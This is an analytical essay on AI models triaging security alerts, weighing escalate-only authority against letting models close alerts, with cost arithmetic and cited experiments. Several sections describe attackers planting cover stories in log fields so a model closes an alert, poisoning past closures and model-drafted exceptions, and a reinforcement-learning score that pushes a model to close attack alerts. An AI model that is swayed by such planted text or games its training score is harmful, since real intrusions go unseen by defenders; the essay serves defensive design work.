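The surveys put roughly the same thing at 28%, 55% and 63%, probably because they reached different kinds of organisation or because respondents meant different things by "investigate". The Ponemon averages make the second explanation more likely. Thirty-seven per cent of 4,330 daily alerts is about 1,600, or 229 for each of the seven staff, which leaves about 2 minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. Dividing averages is rough, but 2 minutes seems too short to check the scanner's address and the test calendar, so either software does part of the work or analysts only glance at many of the alerts counted as investigated.

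The 8 minutes in the example are closer to a first look than to a full investigation. Prophet Security's survey respondents seem to have had something more thorough in mind, since they reported an average of 75 minutes per investigation and a median of about 45. At 45 minutes each, even 100 alerts a day would take 75 hours, more than nine full-time analysts could manage. Eighteen per cent of the SOCs in that survey have fewer than five.

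SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, makes the same point by calculating that 4,500 alerts a day, at 10 minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 full-time analysts who never took a break. The paper also cites SANS's 2025 survey, in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts.

The vendors have an interest in large numbers, so none of the percentages deserves much weight alone. Still, it seems safe to say that many SOCs leave a substantial share of their alerts unread. In Prophet Security's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to have put customer data, running systems or the business at risk.

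In Canale's simulation, simple signatures found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When Canale limited capacity to 100 false positives a day and took the highest-scored alerts first, the same signatures found only 1%. Growth also reduces detection when capacity stays fixed. With a limit of ten false positives a day, one of the better detection pipelines went from finding 62% of attacks to 32% when the number of people and the amount of traffic both grew tenfold. A company under an escalate-only rule would have to hire analysts as fast as its alerts multiply, or accept that its analysts will find a shrinking share of what its rules detect.

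### Tired readers

Analysts also read alerts less carefully as they work through more of them. Albanese and colleagues draw partly on more than a decade of fieldwork in which researchers took jobs as analysts in company and university SOCs. They describe analysts repeatedly applying the same written procedures to alarms that are nearly all false, and link this to fatigue, burnout and a sense that the job is pointless. Thurner and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute burnout to workload, weak support from management and the volume of false positives.

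Fatigue matters for the comparison because escalate-only authority gives analysts more alerts to read, and the extra ones are the dullest. In the example, one in fifteen of the 106 raised alerts is real. The next 194 contain no attack on nearly half of all days. If the longer shift caused analysts to overlook one in ten of the attacks among the alerts they open, they would find 6.9 attacks instead of 7.7. A rested team with a model that can close alerts would find 7, so escalate-only would lose its small lead on days without manipulation. A SOC could measure whether fatigue has an effect that large by planting known attacks early and late in the shift. Against disguised attacks, escalate-only's lead is large enough to remain despite considerable fatigue.

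### When the model raises too much

The example so far assumes that the model raises only a tenth of the harmless alerts. Without that selectivity, the team would not have time to review all the raised alerts each day. Models often do worse. Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, tested eight models on 178 alerts from a small laboratory network. Simulated attacks caused 104 of the alerts, and ordinary activity caused the other 74. Each model received one alert at a time, without its severity, and had to classify it as a real attack or not and rate its urgency.

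The models inflated severity. GPT-4o mini rated 117 of the 136 low-severity alerts too high. The open model Olmo 3 rated all 30 urgent (high or critical) alerts as urgent, but it did the same for 123 of the other 148. The eight models each identified between 37% and 100% of the urgent alerts, but only 16% to 27% of the alerts each model rated urgent actually were. If alerts had been picked at random, about 17% would have been urgent.

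Under escalate-only authority, these errors can only raise severity, because taking the maximum of the rule's and the model's ratings discards model ratings that are too low and keeps those that are too high. With GPT-4o mini's ratings, the number of alerts rated high or critical would have risen from 30 to 99, more than half of the total. Severity would then be of little use to an analyst deciding where to start.

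In these severity results, Rieger and colleagues treated the detection rule's own severity as the correct answer, so a model that recognised a serious attack behind a low-severity rule was marked wrong. That must have happened often, because only 74 of the 178 alerts were harmless, which means at least 62 of the 136 low-severity alerts came from simulated attacks. Some of these may be alerts that an escalate-only model should raise.

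The models also judged whether each alert was a real attack, which is a better test because the researchers knew the correct answers. The table applies four models' rates to the SOC with 1,000 alerts, assuming that analysts read the alerts the model calls attacks before any others. GPT-4o mini, for instance, would flag about 722 harmless alerts and 9.5 real attacks. The analysts could read 41% of these alerts and would find 3.9 attacks.

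| Model | Attack alerts recognised | Harmless alerts called attacks | Attacks found in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 100 of 104 | 67 of 74 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 of 104 | 54 of 74 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 58 of 104 | 8 of 74 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 97 of 104 | 25 of 74 | 8.1 |

Olmo 3 recognised the largest share of attacks but would help the SOC least, with a result barely above the 3 expected from random order. DeepSeek-Reasoner missed nearly half of the attacks but would double Olmo 3's result, because its list is short enough to read. A SOC could therefore gain almost nothing if it chooses an escalate-only model by how few attacks it misses, which seems a natural criterion for a model that can only raise alarms.

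The exact values are unreliable because they apply rates from 74 harmless laboratory alerts to a different mix of alerts, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The test also deliberately gave the models only a two-sentence prompt and no information about the network. Current models with access to that information may well inflate less.

Missing information seems to be a large part of the problem. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups. A large encrypted transfer at night looks like data theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Such a mistake takes the SOC a few minutes every night whether or not the model can close alerts, but under escalate-only authority it can also push a real alert down the queue.

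### Does the restriction defeat the purpose?

A SOC buys a model because it has too many alerts, but escalate-only authority leaves it with all of them and may add more. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI told ITPro that AI in a SOC has to "take workload off you", and that tools people must operate are limited by how much those people can do. His company's survey found that British firms used AI in their SOCs the most but investigated the lowest share of their alerts. Security chiefs interviewed by Thurner and colleagues, who do not sell such a product, also considered automation essential at their alert volumes.

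The objection is right that analysts could put the hours to other use. In the example, the closing model would free 26 hours a day for work such as threat hunting, in which analysts search for intruders that no rule has detected. In Prophet Security's survey, 38% of respondents said that a hunt had found malicious activity their tools had missed. If 26 hours of hunting a day uncovers more than 0.65 of an attack on average, the SOC with the closing model does better on days without manipulation. The survey can't establish whether hunting finds that many, partly because teams with time to hunt probably differ from the others in many ways.

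The strength of the objection depends on how many alerts a team can read. A team that could read only 50 a day would find 3.3 attacks with either design, since it would never get past the 106 alerts that the model rates as suspicious. Only the order of the queue affects what this team finds, and letting the model close alerts would not free any of its time. For a team that can read about 110 alerts a day, the restriction adds almost no detection and turns a queue that the team could finish into one that it never will. With more capacity, a team catches more of the attacks that the model misjudged, up to all ten, and becomes harder to deceive. Escalate-only authority therefore suits a SOC that can already read most of its alerts and so has the least need for a model to reduce them.

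The comparison also depends on whether the SOC would have let the model close alerts. Among the AI users in Prophet Security's survey, 57% still have a person review every verdict before closure. They already spend most of the reading time that a formal restriction would require, so it would add little work. According to Candon, Dropzone installs its agent without permission to change anything. A read-only agent can still reduce work if analysts stop opening the alerts it has called benign, but then it is effectively closing those alerts.

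If a SOC forbids its model to close alerts and then can't keep up, it may switch off detection rules, an effect the arithmetic doesn't include. Forty per cent of Prophet Security's respondents had switched off a rule, or said they might, because they lacked the people to investigate its alerts. The SOC would lose every alert from that rule, including those that even an easily fooled model would have left in the queue.

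## How can the load be cut without letting the model close alerts?

Escalate-only authority restricts only the model, so a SOC can still cut its alert load with better rules, fixed code that closes known harmless alerts, and analyst-approved exceptions. Any of these can also cause the SOC to miss an attack, but the team can read the condition that caused the miss and change it.

### Fixed queries that close known harmless alerts

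The security team at Elastic handles tens of thousands of alerts a month and uses a model only for questions that a fixed query can't answer. When its detection engineers write a rule, they tag it with the kind of alert it produces, and the tag determines which checks run when the rule fires. For alerts that involve a network address, up to 16 queries check for signs that the address belongs to the company. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert and records the reason, without involving a model or an analyst.

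One of these queries searches the records of Okta, a login service, for a sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours that Okta rated as low risk. A cover story in the user agent can't influence this check, because the query doesn't use the user agent. But the published query compares only addresses, so the person who signed in may not be the person in the alert. Suppose an intruder controls a laptop in an office where fifty people share one address. Any colleague's low-risk login in the past day would close the alert about the intruder. Requiring the same user and device would prevent much of this, but fewer alerts would be closed. Since one match is enough to close an alert, every query the team adds is another way for an alert about a real attack to be closed.

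In *WARDEN*, a 2026 master's thesis from Venice, Zane measured how many alerts such a step can remove. WARDEN is a triage system that runs beside a working Wazuh installation. When analysts confirm a false positive, they can store its pattern, such as a rule number with a file path or process name. Fixed code then closes later alerts that match the pattern. This step closed nine of 60 real alerts (15%) in May and June 2026, taking about a tenth of a second for each.

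The analysts agreed with all nine closures, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true error rate of more than a quarter. The 15% is also weak evidence about a full queue, because analysts chose which alerts to submit. A queue that includes every nightly backup and scanner run may well contain more repeats.

Zane also criticizes the patterns for comparing only fields of the current alert and ignoring its context. A process that is routine on a server during the week therefore also passes unnoticed on a Sunday night, when it might mean an intrusion. When a match is uncertain, WARDEN asks a model whether the alert fits the stored pattern, and the model's answer can close the alert. An escalate-only version would send these matches to an analyst instead, perhaps with the model's opinion attached.

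These queries, like a model's closures, have to be tested on known attacks. The SOC can replay the attacks from the addresses and machines that the queries treat as harmless, and count how many alerts stay open.

### Better detection before the queue

Writing rules that fire less often on harmless activity saves more work than closing alerts later. Canale compared several kinds of detection code on the same events in the simulated company described earlier. The last column of the table assumes 8 minutes per alert, as in the example SOC.

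| Detection code | False positives a day | Attacks found | Time to read the false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation rules as first written | 4,310 | 69% | 575 hours |
| The same rules after tuning | 62 | 60% | 8 hours |
| Tuned fusion of weak signals | 11 | 63% | 1.5 hours |
| Tuned fusion across linked people and machines | 19 | 71% | 2.5 hours |

Tuning here means writing exceptions automatically. During a 12-hour warm-up, the software recorded which rules fired on harmless activity by each person or machine, then suppressed those combinations afterwards. This removed almost 99% of the false positives but lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points.

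Fusion goes further by no longer treating each rule hit as an alert. A hit becomes a signal that adds to a running risk score for the person or machine concerned:

```
weight of a signal:  w = s / (1 + f/10)
new risk:            r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)
```

Here s is the signal's own score and f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so common signals count for less. For example, if three rules whose signals all score 0.9 fire 5, 20 and 80 times a day, their signals get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the first two rules fire on the same laptop, its risk rises to 0.72, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The first and third together raise it only to 0.64, so no alert appears.

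The last version in the table also passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked people, devices and services, so that a strange login and a strange program on the same person's laptop add up. With a limit of ten false positives a day, it found 81% of the attacks that crossed several systems, compared with 62% without the links.

All of this is fixed code that ignores explanations, so it fits an escalate-only design. But a rule hit that stays below the threshold never becomes an alert, so the rule floor doesn't protect it. A SOC that adopts fusion should therefore list the severe rules that still raise an alert by themselves, as some of Canale's pipelines do.

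An attacker can also exploit the scoring by waiting, because the risk halves every six hours. If the intruder on that laptop waits six hours between the two steps, the first signal fades from 0.6 to 0.3, and the second raises the total only to 0.51. A longer half-life would catch this but would also produce more false positives, which rose from 9.7 to 120 a day when the half-life went from 1 hour to 24.

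The discount for common signals has a similar weakness. In one experiment, the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, so the signal "program never seen before" became common. Fusion's detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. An attacker could try to cause this deliberately by triggering a rule with harmless activity until the rule counts for little. A separate classifier that examined the program files restored detection in the experiment.

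The biggest loss of detection is among attacks that appeared after the rules were tuned. Sixteen of the 26 attack types existed when Canale tuned the rules, and the other ten came later. Tuned rules found 85% of the older types and 22% of the newer ones. For tuned fusion across linked people and machines, the rates were 97% and 30%. These figures don't show how much of the loss comes from exceptions that hid the new attacks and how much from rules that nobody had written. Either way, a short queue is weak evidence that there are no new attacks. An escalate-only model might help here, because it could read the signals below the threshold and add findings without putting any existing alert at risk.

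Real SOCs are unlikely to get down to 11 false positives a day. The simulation records every layer of the company and gives the detection code complete tables of who owns which device. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which cover a single source and lack such tables, the same pipelines found the red team only once when limited to 100 false positives a day.

Huynh and colleagues use a much simpler method for low-severity events. Their system puts these events on a watchlist and can escalate them if the activity repeats. Administrators have less to read, but an attack that triggers a single low-severity rule once may stay on the watchlist unread.

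### Less time per alert

The remaining alerts need analysts, who spend much of their time moving between tools. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, from a 2026 workshop on SOCs) measures how much of this time a model can save. The researchers worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and built an assistant on an open-weight model that runs inside the university's network. The assistant searches the logs, looks up addresses and devices, and drafts a report for the analyst to check.

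They timed themselves triaging eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with the assistant, and did half of them by hand first. The assistant was faster on seven of the eight, and the paper reports an average time saving of about 40%. In the published times, the total fell 36%, from 105 minutes to 68.

The order mattered a great deal. On tickets that the researchers had already worked through by hand, the assistant appeared to save 56%. On tickets where they used the assistant first, it saved only 4%, because they already knew the case when they repeated it by hand. It is fairer to compare first attempts with first attempts and repeats with repeats:

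| Average time per ticket | By hand | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 15 min 54 s | 9 min 59 s |
| Second attempt | 10 min 24 s | 6 min 56 s |

Each row shows a saving of about a third, which happens to match what security staff estimated in the vendor survey cited earlier. The evidence is still thin because each average covers four tickets, the two columns of a row cover different tickets, and the people who timed the work had built the tool. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge this bias.

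Elastic claims much more, saying that an investigation that took 30 minutes by hand now finishes in under 3. This is the company's own figure for its own product, and it covers only the time the software takes to reach a verdict, not the time an analyst needs to check it. The pipeline also exceeds escalate-only authority because its model closes alerts that it classifies as false positives with high confidence.

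However, its evidence collection would suit an escalate-only design, and most of that collection needs no model. Fixed queries search more than 20 sources for things like the user's role and devices, recent login locations, and other alerts on the same person or machine in the past 72 hours. The workflow puts the results into one note for the models, and analysts also see the note if a case opens.

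Evidence saves time only if analysts can rely on it. Elastic reports that its models' verdicts at first matched its analysts' verdicts only about 60% of the time. The analysts stopped reading the summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than doing the triage by hand.

A case from Zane shows what a useful summary can look like. An administrator had removed 13 accounts from the most powerful group in a customer's network, and each removal raised an alert. In just under five minutes, WARDEN established that nearly all the accounts were already deactivated and that the administrator's other activity looked normal. It had not established which computer the administrator had logged in from, so it left the case to an analyst and listed that check first. Six more recommendations followed, several about how the customer handles departing staff. Zane considers such digressions a weakness because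 they lengthen the investigation and the report.

Faster reading and fixed closures together may still not be enough. In the SOC with 1,000 alerts a day, cutting reading time per alert by one third lets the team read 450. If fixed queries close 15%, as in WARDEN's test, 850 remain and 400 of those go unread. The team could finish the queue only if fixed code removed 55% of the alerts.

### Exceptions that a model drafts

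A model can help reach such a share by proposing exceptions. It can read hundreds of closed cases under one rule, find what they have in common and draft a condition for a person to approve. Elastic says its investigation reports already include a field for suggested changes to the rule.

A false positive from the university SOC shows how such a draft could hide an attack. A rule for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request, looked for the function REVERSE, which attackers use to disguise those commands. The rule fired on a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. Banstola and colleagues' assistant first called the request malicious and advised isolating the machine. After the analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, it recognised the file name and changed its verdict.

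Now suppose that such images trigger the rule every day and a model drafts an exception. Both conditions below are invented.

```
draft:     no alert if the address contains ".png"
narrower:  no alert if the request has no parameters and no body,
           and the server's own record shows that it sent a stored image
```

The draft exception would end these false alarms, but it would also hide a real injection if the attacker added a parameter the application ignores, such as `&x=.png`, to the address. An analyst who tests the draft on last month's alerts will probably find no problem, because attackers had no reason to add ".png" before the exception existed. A better test is to add the exempted text to recorded attacks and check that the rule still fires.

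The narrower condition depends on what the server did. A client can request any file name, but it can't easily make the server log that it served a stored image when the request ran a database query.

The draft has the same flaw as the exception for "AcmeScan" user agents, because an attacker can prevent the alert by copying the exempted text. Such an exception is even worse than a model that can be fooled by cover stories, since a cover story often fails but the exempted text works every time, on every machine the exception covers.

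A patient attacker may be able to get a new exception written instead of finding an existing one. They send harmless requests that trigger the rule, each containing the same unusual string, and analysts correctly close the alerts as false positives. The model detects the string and drafts an exception for alerts that contain it. The evidence for the exception looks excellent to the person who has to approve it, since every past alert with that string was harmless. Once that person approves it, the attacker adds the string to a real attack.

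Fixed code can block this route by checking each draft before a person sees it and rejecting any that relies only on fields the client wrote. An approved exception should also apply only to one rule and a named group of machines, and should expire unless somebody renews it. If the system keeps counting the events that an exception hides, a sudden increase will at least be visible.

### Past closures as a route back to suppression

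Past cases can have a similar effect to an exception, but without a written condition that somebody can inspect. In the pipeline Elastic describes, a model receives the closed cases from the past 30 days for the rule that fired, with instructions to treat the analysts' closure reasons and summaries as the truth. It reports how many earlier alerts were harmless and what they had in common, and a second model uses this report when it investigates the new alert.

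After this and other changes, agreement between the models' verdicts and the analysts' closure reasons rose from 60% to 92%. The company again measured this itself, and like the share of correct closures, the figure is weak evidence about missed attacks. In Elastic's example of a rule with 48 false positives in 50 alerts, a program that always answered "false positive" would reach 96% agreement.

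Elastic also added a button to its chat messages that accepts the model's verdict, fills in the closure notes and closes the case. This saves time but makes the history that the model learns from less reliable. Suppose the model wrongly classifies an intruder's first step as harmless and a busy analyst clicks the button. For the next 30 days, the system presents that closure as a human judgement. If the intruder's second step triggers the same rule in that time, the model has a precedent for classifying it as harmless too, and the summary shown to the analyst cites the earlier case. The button also makes the 92% figure harder to interpret, because each click automatically counts as agreement with the model.

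According to Elastic, giving the model that reads past cases no tools ensures that injected text can't override its behaviour. This does limit what the model can do, but an attacker's text may have influenced the comments and summaries it reads from earlier cases. The model can still reach a wrong conclusion and pass it on to the next model.

With WARDEN's stored patterns, the same kind of error can close alerts directly. If an analyst trusts a mistaken report from the model and stores the case as a known false positive, fixed code will close every later alert that matches. The model's mistake then causes those closures, even though the code never reads the model's output and so seems to satisfy the condition that automatic closures must ignore the model.

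To prevent this, the system has to record how each alert was closed. A case should count as a human judgement, and support an exception or a stored pattern, only if an analyst checked the evidence before seeing the model's verdict. The model may use any earlier attack that triggered the same rule as a reason to escalate. Earlier false positives are safer shown as a plain count beside the alert, with a note of how many involved the same user and machine.

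## When could a model be allowed to close some alerts?

Letting a model close an alert makes sense if reviewing it would cost more than the loss the review is expected to prevent. A serious intrusion costs far more than an analyst's time, so the chance that the alert is real has to be very small.

### The break-even point

Four quantities decide whether closing an alert pays:

- p is the chance that the alert concerns an attack.
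- q is the chance that no other alert would reveal that attack.
- L is the loss if the attack goes unnoticed.
- c is the cost of having an analyst review the alert.

Closing the alert always saves c. It leads to the loss L only if the alert concerned an attack and nothing else reveals it, which has a probability of p × q. Closing therefore pays when

```
p × q × L < c,   or   p < c / (q × L)
```

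Suppose an analyst who costs 60 dollars an hour takes 8 minutes to review an alert, so c is 8 dollars, and a missed attack costs 100,000 dollars.

```
no other alert would reveal the attack (q = 1):   p < 8 / 100,000 = 1 in 12,500
nine in ten attacks would show up anyway (q = 0.1):  p < 8 / 10,000 = 1 in 1,250
```

The break-even chance assumes the analyst would recognise the attack. If analysts miss half of the real attacks they review, a review is half as useful and the break-even chance doubles. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) also treats triage as a choice between escalating and closing in which a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm. It proposes adjusting the confidence shown to analysts to reflect that difference.

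Whether a model's closures meet the condition depends on how common attacks are in the queue as well as on the model's error rates. When attacks are rare,

```
p among closed alerts ≈ share of attacks in the queue × (share of attack alerts closed / share of harmless alerts closed)
```

In the earlier example, a SOC received 1,000 alerts a day, of which 1% were real attacks. The model closed 30% of the attack alerts and 90% of the harmless ones, so about one closed alert in 300 was an attack. Each closure saves $8 but has an expected cost of about $330. To break even with q = 1, the model could close no more than 0.7% of the attack alerts.

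At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, only about one alert in 10,000 came from a successful attack. With the same error rates, one closed alert in 30,000 would come from a successful attack, and letting the model close alerts would be worthwhile. The same model can therefore be far too dangerous for one SOC and worth using in another. A SOC that has let a model close alerts for a year may not know which kind it is, because its records don't include the attacks whose alerts the model closed.

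The calculation also changes if the SOC can't buy more analyst time. Reading one alert then means leaving another unread and accepting the expected loss from it. The team should read the alerts with the highest p × q × L, and the rest go unread whether or not the model closes them.

### When the attacker supplies the evidence

The strongest reason to distrust this calculation is that the attacker can influence the evidence behind p. Suppose a SOC has checked 20,000 closures and found one attack among them. At that rate, the calculation favors closing. An attacker then finds a false explanation that gets the model to close alerts. The model gives the attacker's next alert the same rating as the earlier 20,000, but the chance that it is an attack is 100%, not 1 in 20,000.

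An estimate of p is an average over alerts that look alike. It works for accidents and ordinary mistakes, which don't adapt to the model. But an attacker can study which alerts the model closes and design attacks that raise similar ones. The attacker will also prefer a valuable target (a high L) and a technique that raises only one alert (a high q). Averages from past incidents can therefore be too low for p, L and q.

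One response is to lower the estimate only on evidence that the attacker can't write, such as the test calendar. This helps most against outsiders, because an intruder who controls an employee's account and laptop can also produce trusted records, such as a normal login from a known device.

### Limits by severity

The simplest restriction is to let the model close only alerts that the detection rule rates as low severity. Severity then serves as a rough measure of L. If a missed attack behind a low-severity alert costs 1,000 dollars on average, the break-even chance rises to 1 in 125, which a good model might achieve.

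The severity has to be the one the rule assigned, because otherwise the model could downgrade an alert and then close it. But even that severity describes only the event the rule matched, and a minor event can be the only visible part of a major attack. Simulated attacks caused nearly half of the low-severity alerts in the test by Rieger and colleagues, and real attackers can choose techniques that trigger only low-severity rules. A severity limit works better if fixed code first combines related alerts, so that a minor event next to other suspicious activity no longer counts as low risk.

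### Confidence gates

A confidence gate adds a condition on the model's stated confidence. Some commercial products offer this, including Charlotte AI, a triage product from the security company CrowdStrike. Its customers can set confidence thresholds and adjust the model's role to their tolerance for risk, according to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025).

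Canale tested a gate on the simulated company's alerts. The gate raised the confidence needed to close an alert from 0.7 to 0.9 and required the detection code's risk score to be below 0.9.

| Flash-lite | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts closed | 31 of 59 | 17 of 59 |
| Detected attacks lost | 17 of 39 | 11 of 39 |
| False positives left per day | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| Attacks closed by an adaptive attacker within eight attempts | 56% | 30% |

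The gate recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and added only about seven false positives over the day and a half that counted, but the model still lost 28% of the detected attacks. The gate also cut the adaptive attacker's success against Gemini 4 from 17% to 8%, or from four attacks to two. Some cover stories still passed the gate. One, written into the reason for using emergency access, described an automated test and cited a maintenance ticket.

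A confidence threshold of 0.9 is far below the break-even point, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 12,500. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Even a perfectly calibrated "90% benign" leaves a one in ten chance of an attack. Getting below 1 in 12,500 would take a well-calibrated confidence above 0.99992.

Models can't judge their own certainty nearly that finely. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Flash-lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) examined how often a model's high confidence would let insecure code pass a review gate. It found that GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence was off by 46 to 48 percentage points on average,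 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by about 25. These two are older models doing a different task, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

Good calibration on average might not be enough either. *Escalate or Close* (2026), which studies triage of web attacks, cites a finding by Liu that a low average error can hide attacks that a model labels safe with high confidence, and a confidence gate would let those attacks through. It also cites a small security model whose calibration did not hold outside the kinds of data it was trained on.

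### Models that always state the same confidence

A gate can stop working without any attacker. Canale trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on labelled alerts, so that a company could run it without sending its logs elsewhere. The example answers in the training data all had a confidence of 0.9, and the trained model then gave 0.9 in every answer. Since the gate required a confidence of at least 0.9, every "benign" verdict met that condition, and only the condition on risk still had any effect.

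Canale recommends leaving stated confidence out of the training examples and calculating confidence outside the model's text. One way is to calibrate the probability the model assigned to its verdict, using alerts held out of training. Canale did not test this.

Some versions of the model also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and receives a score for each. The score shows how easily training can set the wrong break-even point:

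| | False positive | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model closes the alert | +1 | −1 |
| Model sends it for review | 0 | +0.5 |

If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it for review scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores better whenever p is below 40%, a threshold 5,000 times the break-even chance of 1 in 12,500.

Before reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of alerts about attack types absent from its training. After it, the share was between 43% and 86% across six runs. Two of those runs used a fivefold penalty for closing an attack, with mixed results. The scoring is a plausible cause of the increase, but Canale could not confirm it because the constant 0.9 hid the model's estimate of how likely an attack was. A second pass through the labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, reduced the share to 13%.

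### Requiring evidence that the activity was harmless

A SOC can judge a model's verdict by what it is based on rather than by how sure the model is. Tsegai and colleagues built this into AIDA, the three-agent design that dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts. AIDA may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may dismiss one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert.

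The first agent can make up to five searches before proposing a verdict. It must treat an empty search as inconclusive unless the result supports a harmless explanation. The second agent then challenges the proposal, and the third either decides or asks for another round, up to a total of three.

AIDA investigated more thoroughly before dismissing an alert (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.3), whereas the five simpler designs searched about equally in both cases. Only 10 of its 225 investigations of attack alerts included an empty search result, compared with at least 97 for each of the other designs. With GPT-4.1, an investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with 8 dollars for a review.

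The reduction in missed attacks probably comes from how the first agent searches and from its instructions about empty results, while the later agents mainly reduce false alarms. The stricter final decision doesn't seem to be the cause. On the main sample, the third agent never asked for another round and never turned a proposed dismissal into an escalation. It reversed 31 proposals, each time closing a harmless alert that the first agent had proposed to escalate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent alone and the full system each dismissed four.

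The misses behind the 3.1% were also unevenly spread across the attack phases. AIDA missed 3 of the 220 alerts from the two noisy scanning phases. The other 5 alerts concerned a scan for network services and the intruder gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed 4 of them. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but missing one of them does more harm than missing one of the many from a noisy scan.

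AIDA's dismissals were correct 99.3% of the time, so one in 145 was an attack. That rate is well above either break-even point, but attacks made up 18% of the sample, far more than in most real queues. If AIDA's error rates held in a queue where 1% of alerts are real, about one dismissal in 3,100 would be an attack. Closing alerts would then be worthwhile if other alerts revealed nine in ten attacks, but not if each attack triggered only one alert.

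Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second recorded intrusion, where it missed 1 of 20 attack alerts. The first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, found nothing except the original alert, and dismissed it. The other two agents accepted the dismissal because they were reading the same incomplete search results, so the evidence looked complete to them too.

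One of the paper's examples shows why the word "complete" matters. A user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The first agent classified this as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The second reported no failed logins and none from outside, and the third closed the alert. Closing it was correct, but the decision rested largely on the absence of suspicious records. An intruder who already had the password and was using that person's computer could have left much the same records.

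A false explanation can also count as positive evidence. To prevent this, a SOC could require the ticket check described earlier before closing an alert. The model would name a ticket, and fixed code would close the alert only if the register confirmed that the ticket applied. This goes beyond escalate-only authority because the model's output can lead to a closure, but an attacker who fooled the model would also need a genuine record that matched the attack. Tsegai and colleagues suggest giving AIDA access to approved maintenance and change records but have not tested this.

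### A complete pipeline

Canale's complete pipeline is the best available test of several limits working together. It combines the tuned fusion across linked people and machines described in the previous section with three restrictions on the model:

1. Rare, severe signals go straight to the analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to the analysts, without a call to the model.
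3. The model may close a remaining alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale ran the pipeline on three two-day simulations with a total of 209 attacks. The detection code found 127 of them, and 102 of those (80%) reached the analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. Whether the other 25 reached the analysts depended on those verdicts.

| Model at the end of the pipeline | False positives left per day | Attacks lost, out of the 25 |
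|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
| Qwen, one pass through the examples | 2.2 | 15 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Qwen, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 removed two thirds of the false positives without missing an attack. The Qwen model that left the fewest false positives missed the most attacks, and a SOC that compared these models only by queue length would choose it.

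Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack and 61 that did not. No attack disappeared because each had at least one other alert, so the result depended on this overlap rather than on recognising every attack. In the formula, p was very high among the closed alerts and q was close to zero. The linked fusion produces the overlap by raising alerts on several of the people and machines that an attack touches. With simpler fusion, the same model kept 37% of the attacks in one simulation, compared with 67% in the complete pipeline, and left the same number of false positives.

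Without the gate's conditions on risk and confidence, Gemini 4 would have missed four attacks but left about 2.5 fewer false positives a day.

Canale then settled on a configuration and generated three new simulations. Gemini 4 again left 5.8 false positives a day, but this time it lost 4 of the 128 attacks that the detection code had found. Two of the four were types that did not exist when Canale tuned the rules. The new simulations are the fairer test because Canale chose the design without seeing them.

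An adaptive attacker did not defeat the pipeline, although the test was small. Only 8 of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had a field the attacker could write to. One of the eight dropped out of the test because Gemini 4 closed the attack's only alert before the attacker had added any text. Gemini 4 had kept the same alert open in the earlier run, so the count of zero lost attacks was partly luck. The attacker got four attempts at each of the other seven and made Gemini 4 close the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks stayed visible through another alert that the attacker's text could not reach. With zero losses in seven attacks, the true loss rate could still be as high as about a third.

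### What each saved attack would cost

Canale did not test an escalate-only version, but the row without a model gives an estimate of the minimum number of alerts that would stay in the queue. An escalate-only model can't remove any of those alerts, so analysts would still receive all 127 attacks and 17.8 false positives a day, plus any alerts the model added. This inference assumes that the analysts can read everything.

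In the first three simulations, escalate-only authority would have saved no attacks compared with Gemini 4 behind its limits. In the new ones, it would have saved four:

```
extra false positives:  (20.0 − 5.8) a day × 4.5 days ≈ 64
attacks saved:          4
price per attack:       64 / 4 = 16 false positives ≈ 2 hours ≈ 128 dollars
```

Pooling all six simulations raises the number of false positives analysts would have to read to about 30 per attack. They would also have to read the alerts about attacks that were already visible elsewhere. If Gemini 4 closed these in the same proportion as in the first three simulations, the total reading would nearly triple. The estimate is rough in any case, because the model lost four attacks and could by chance have lost one or ten.

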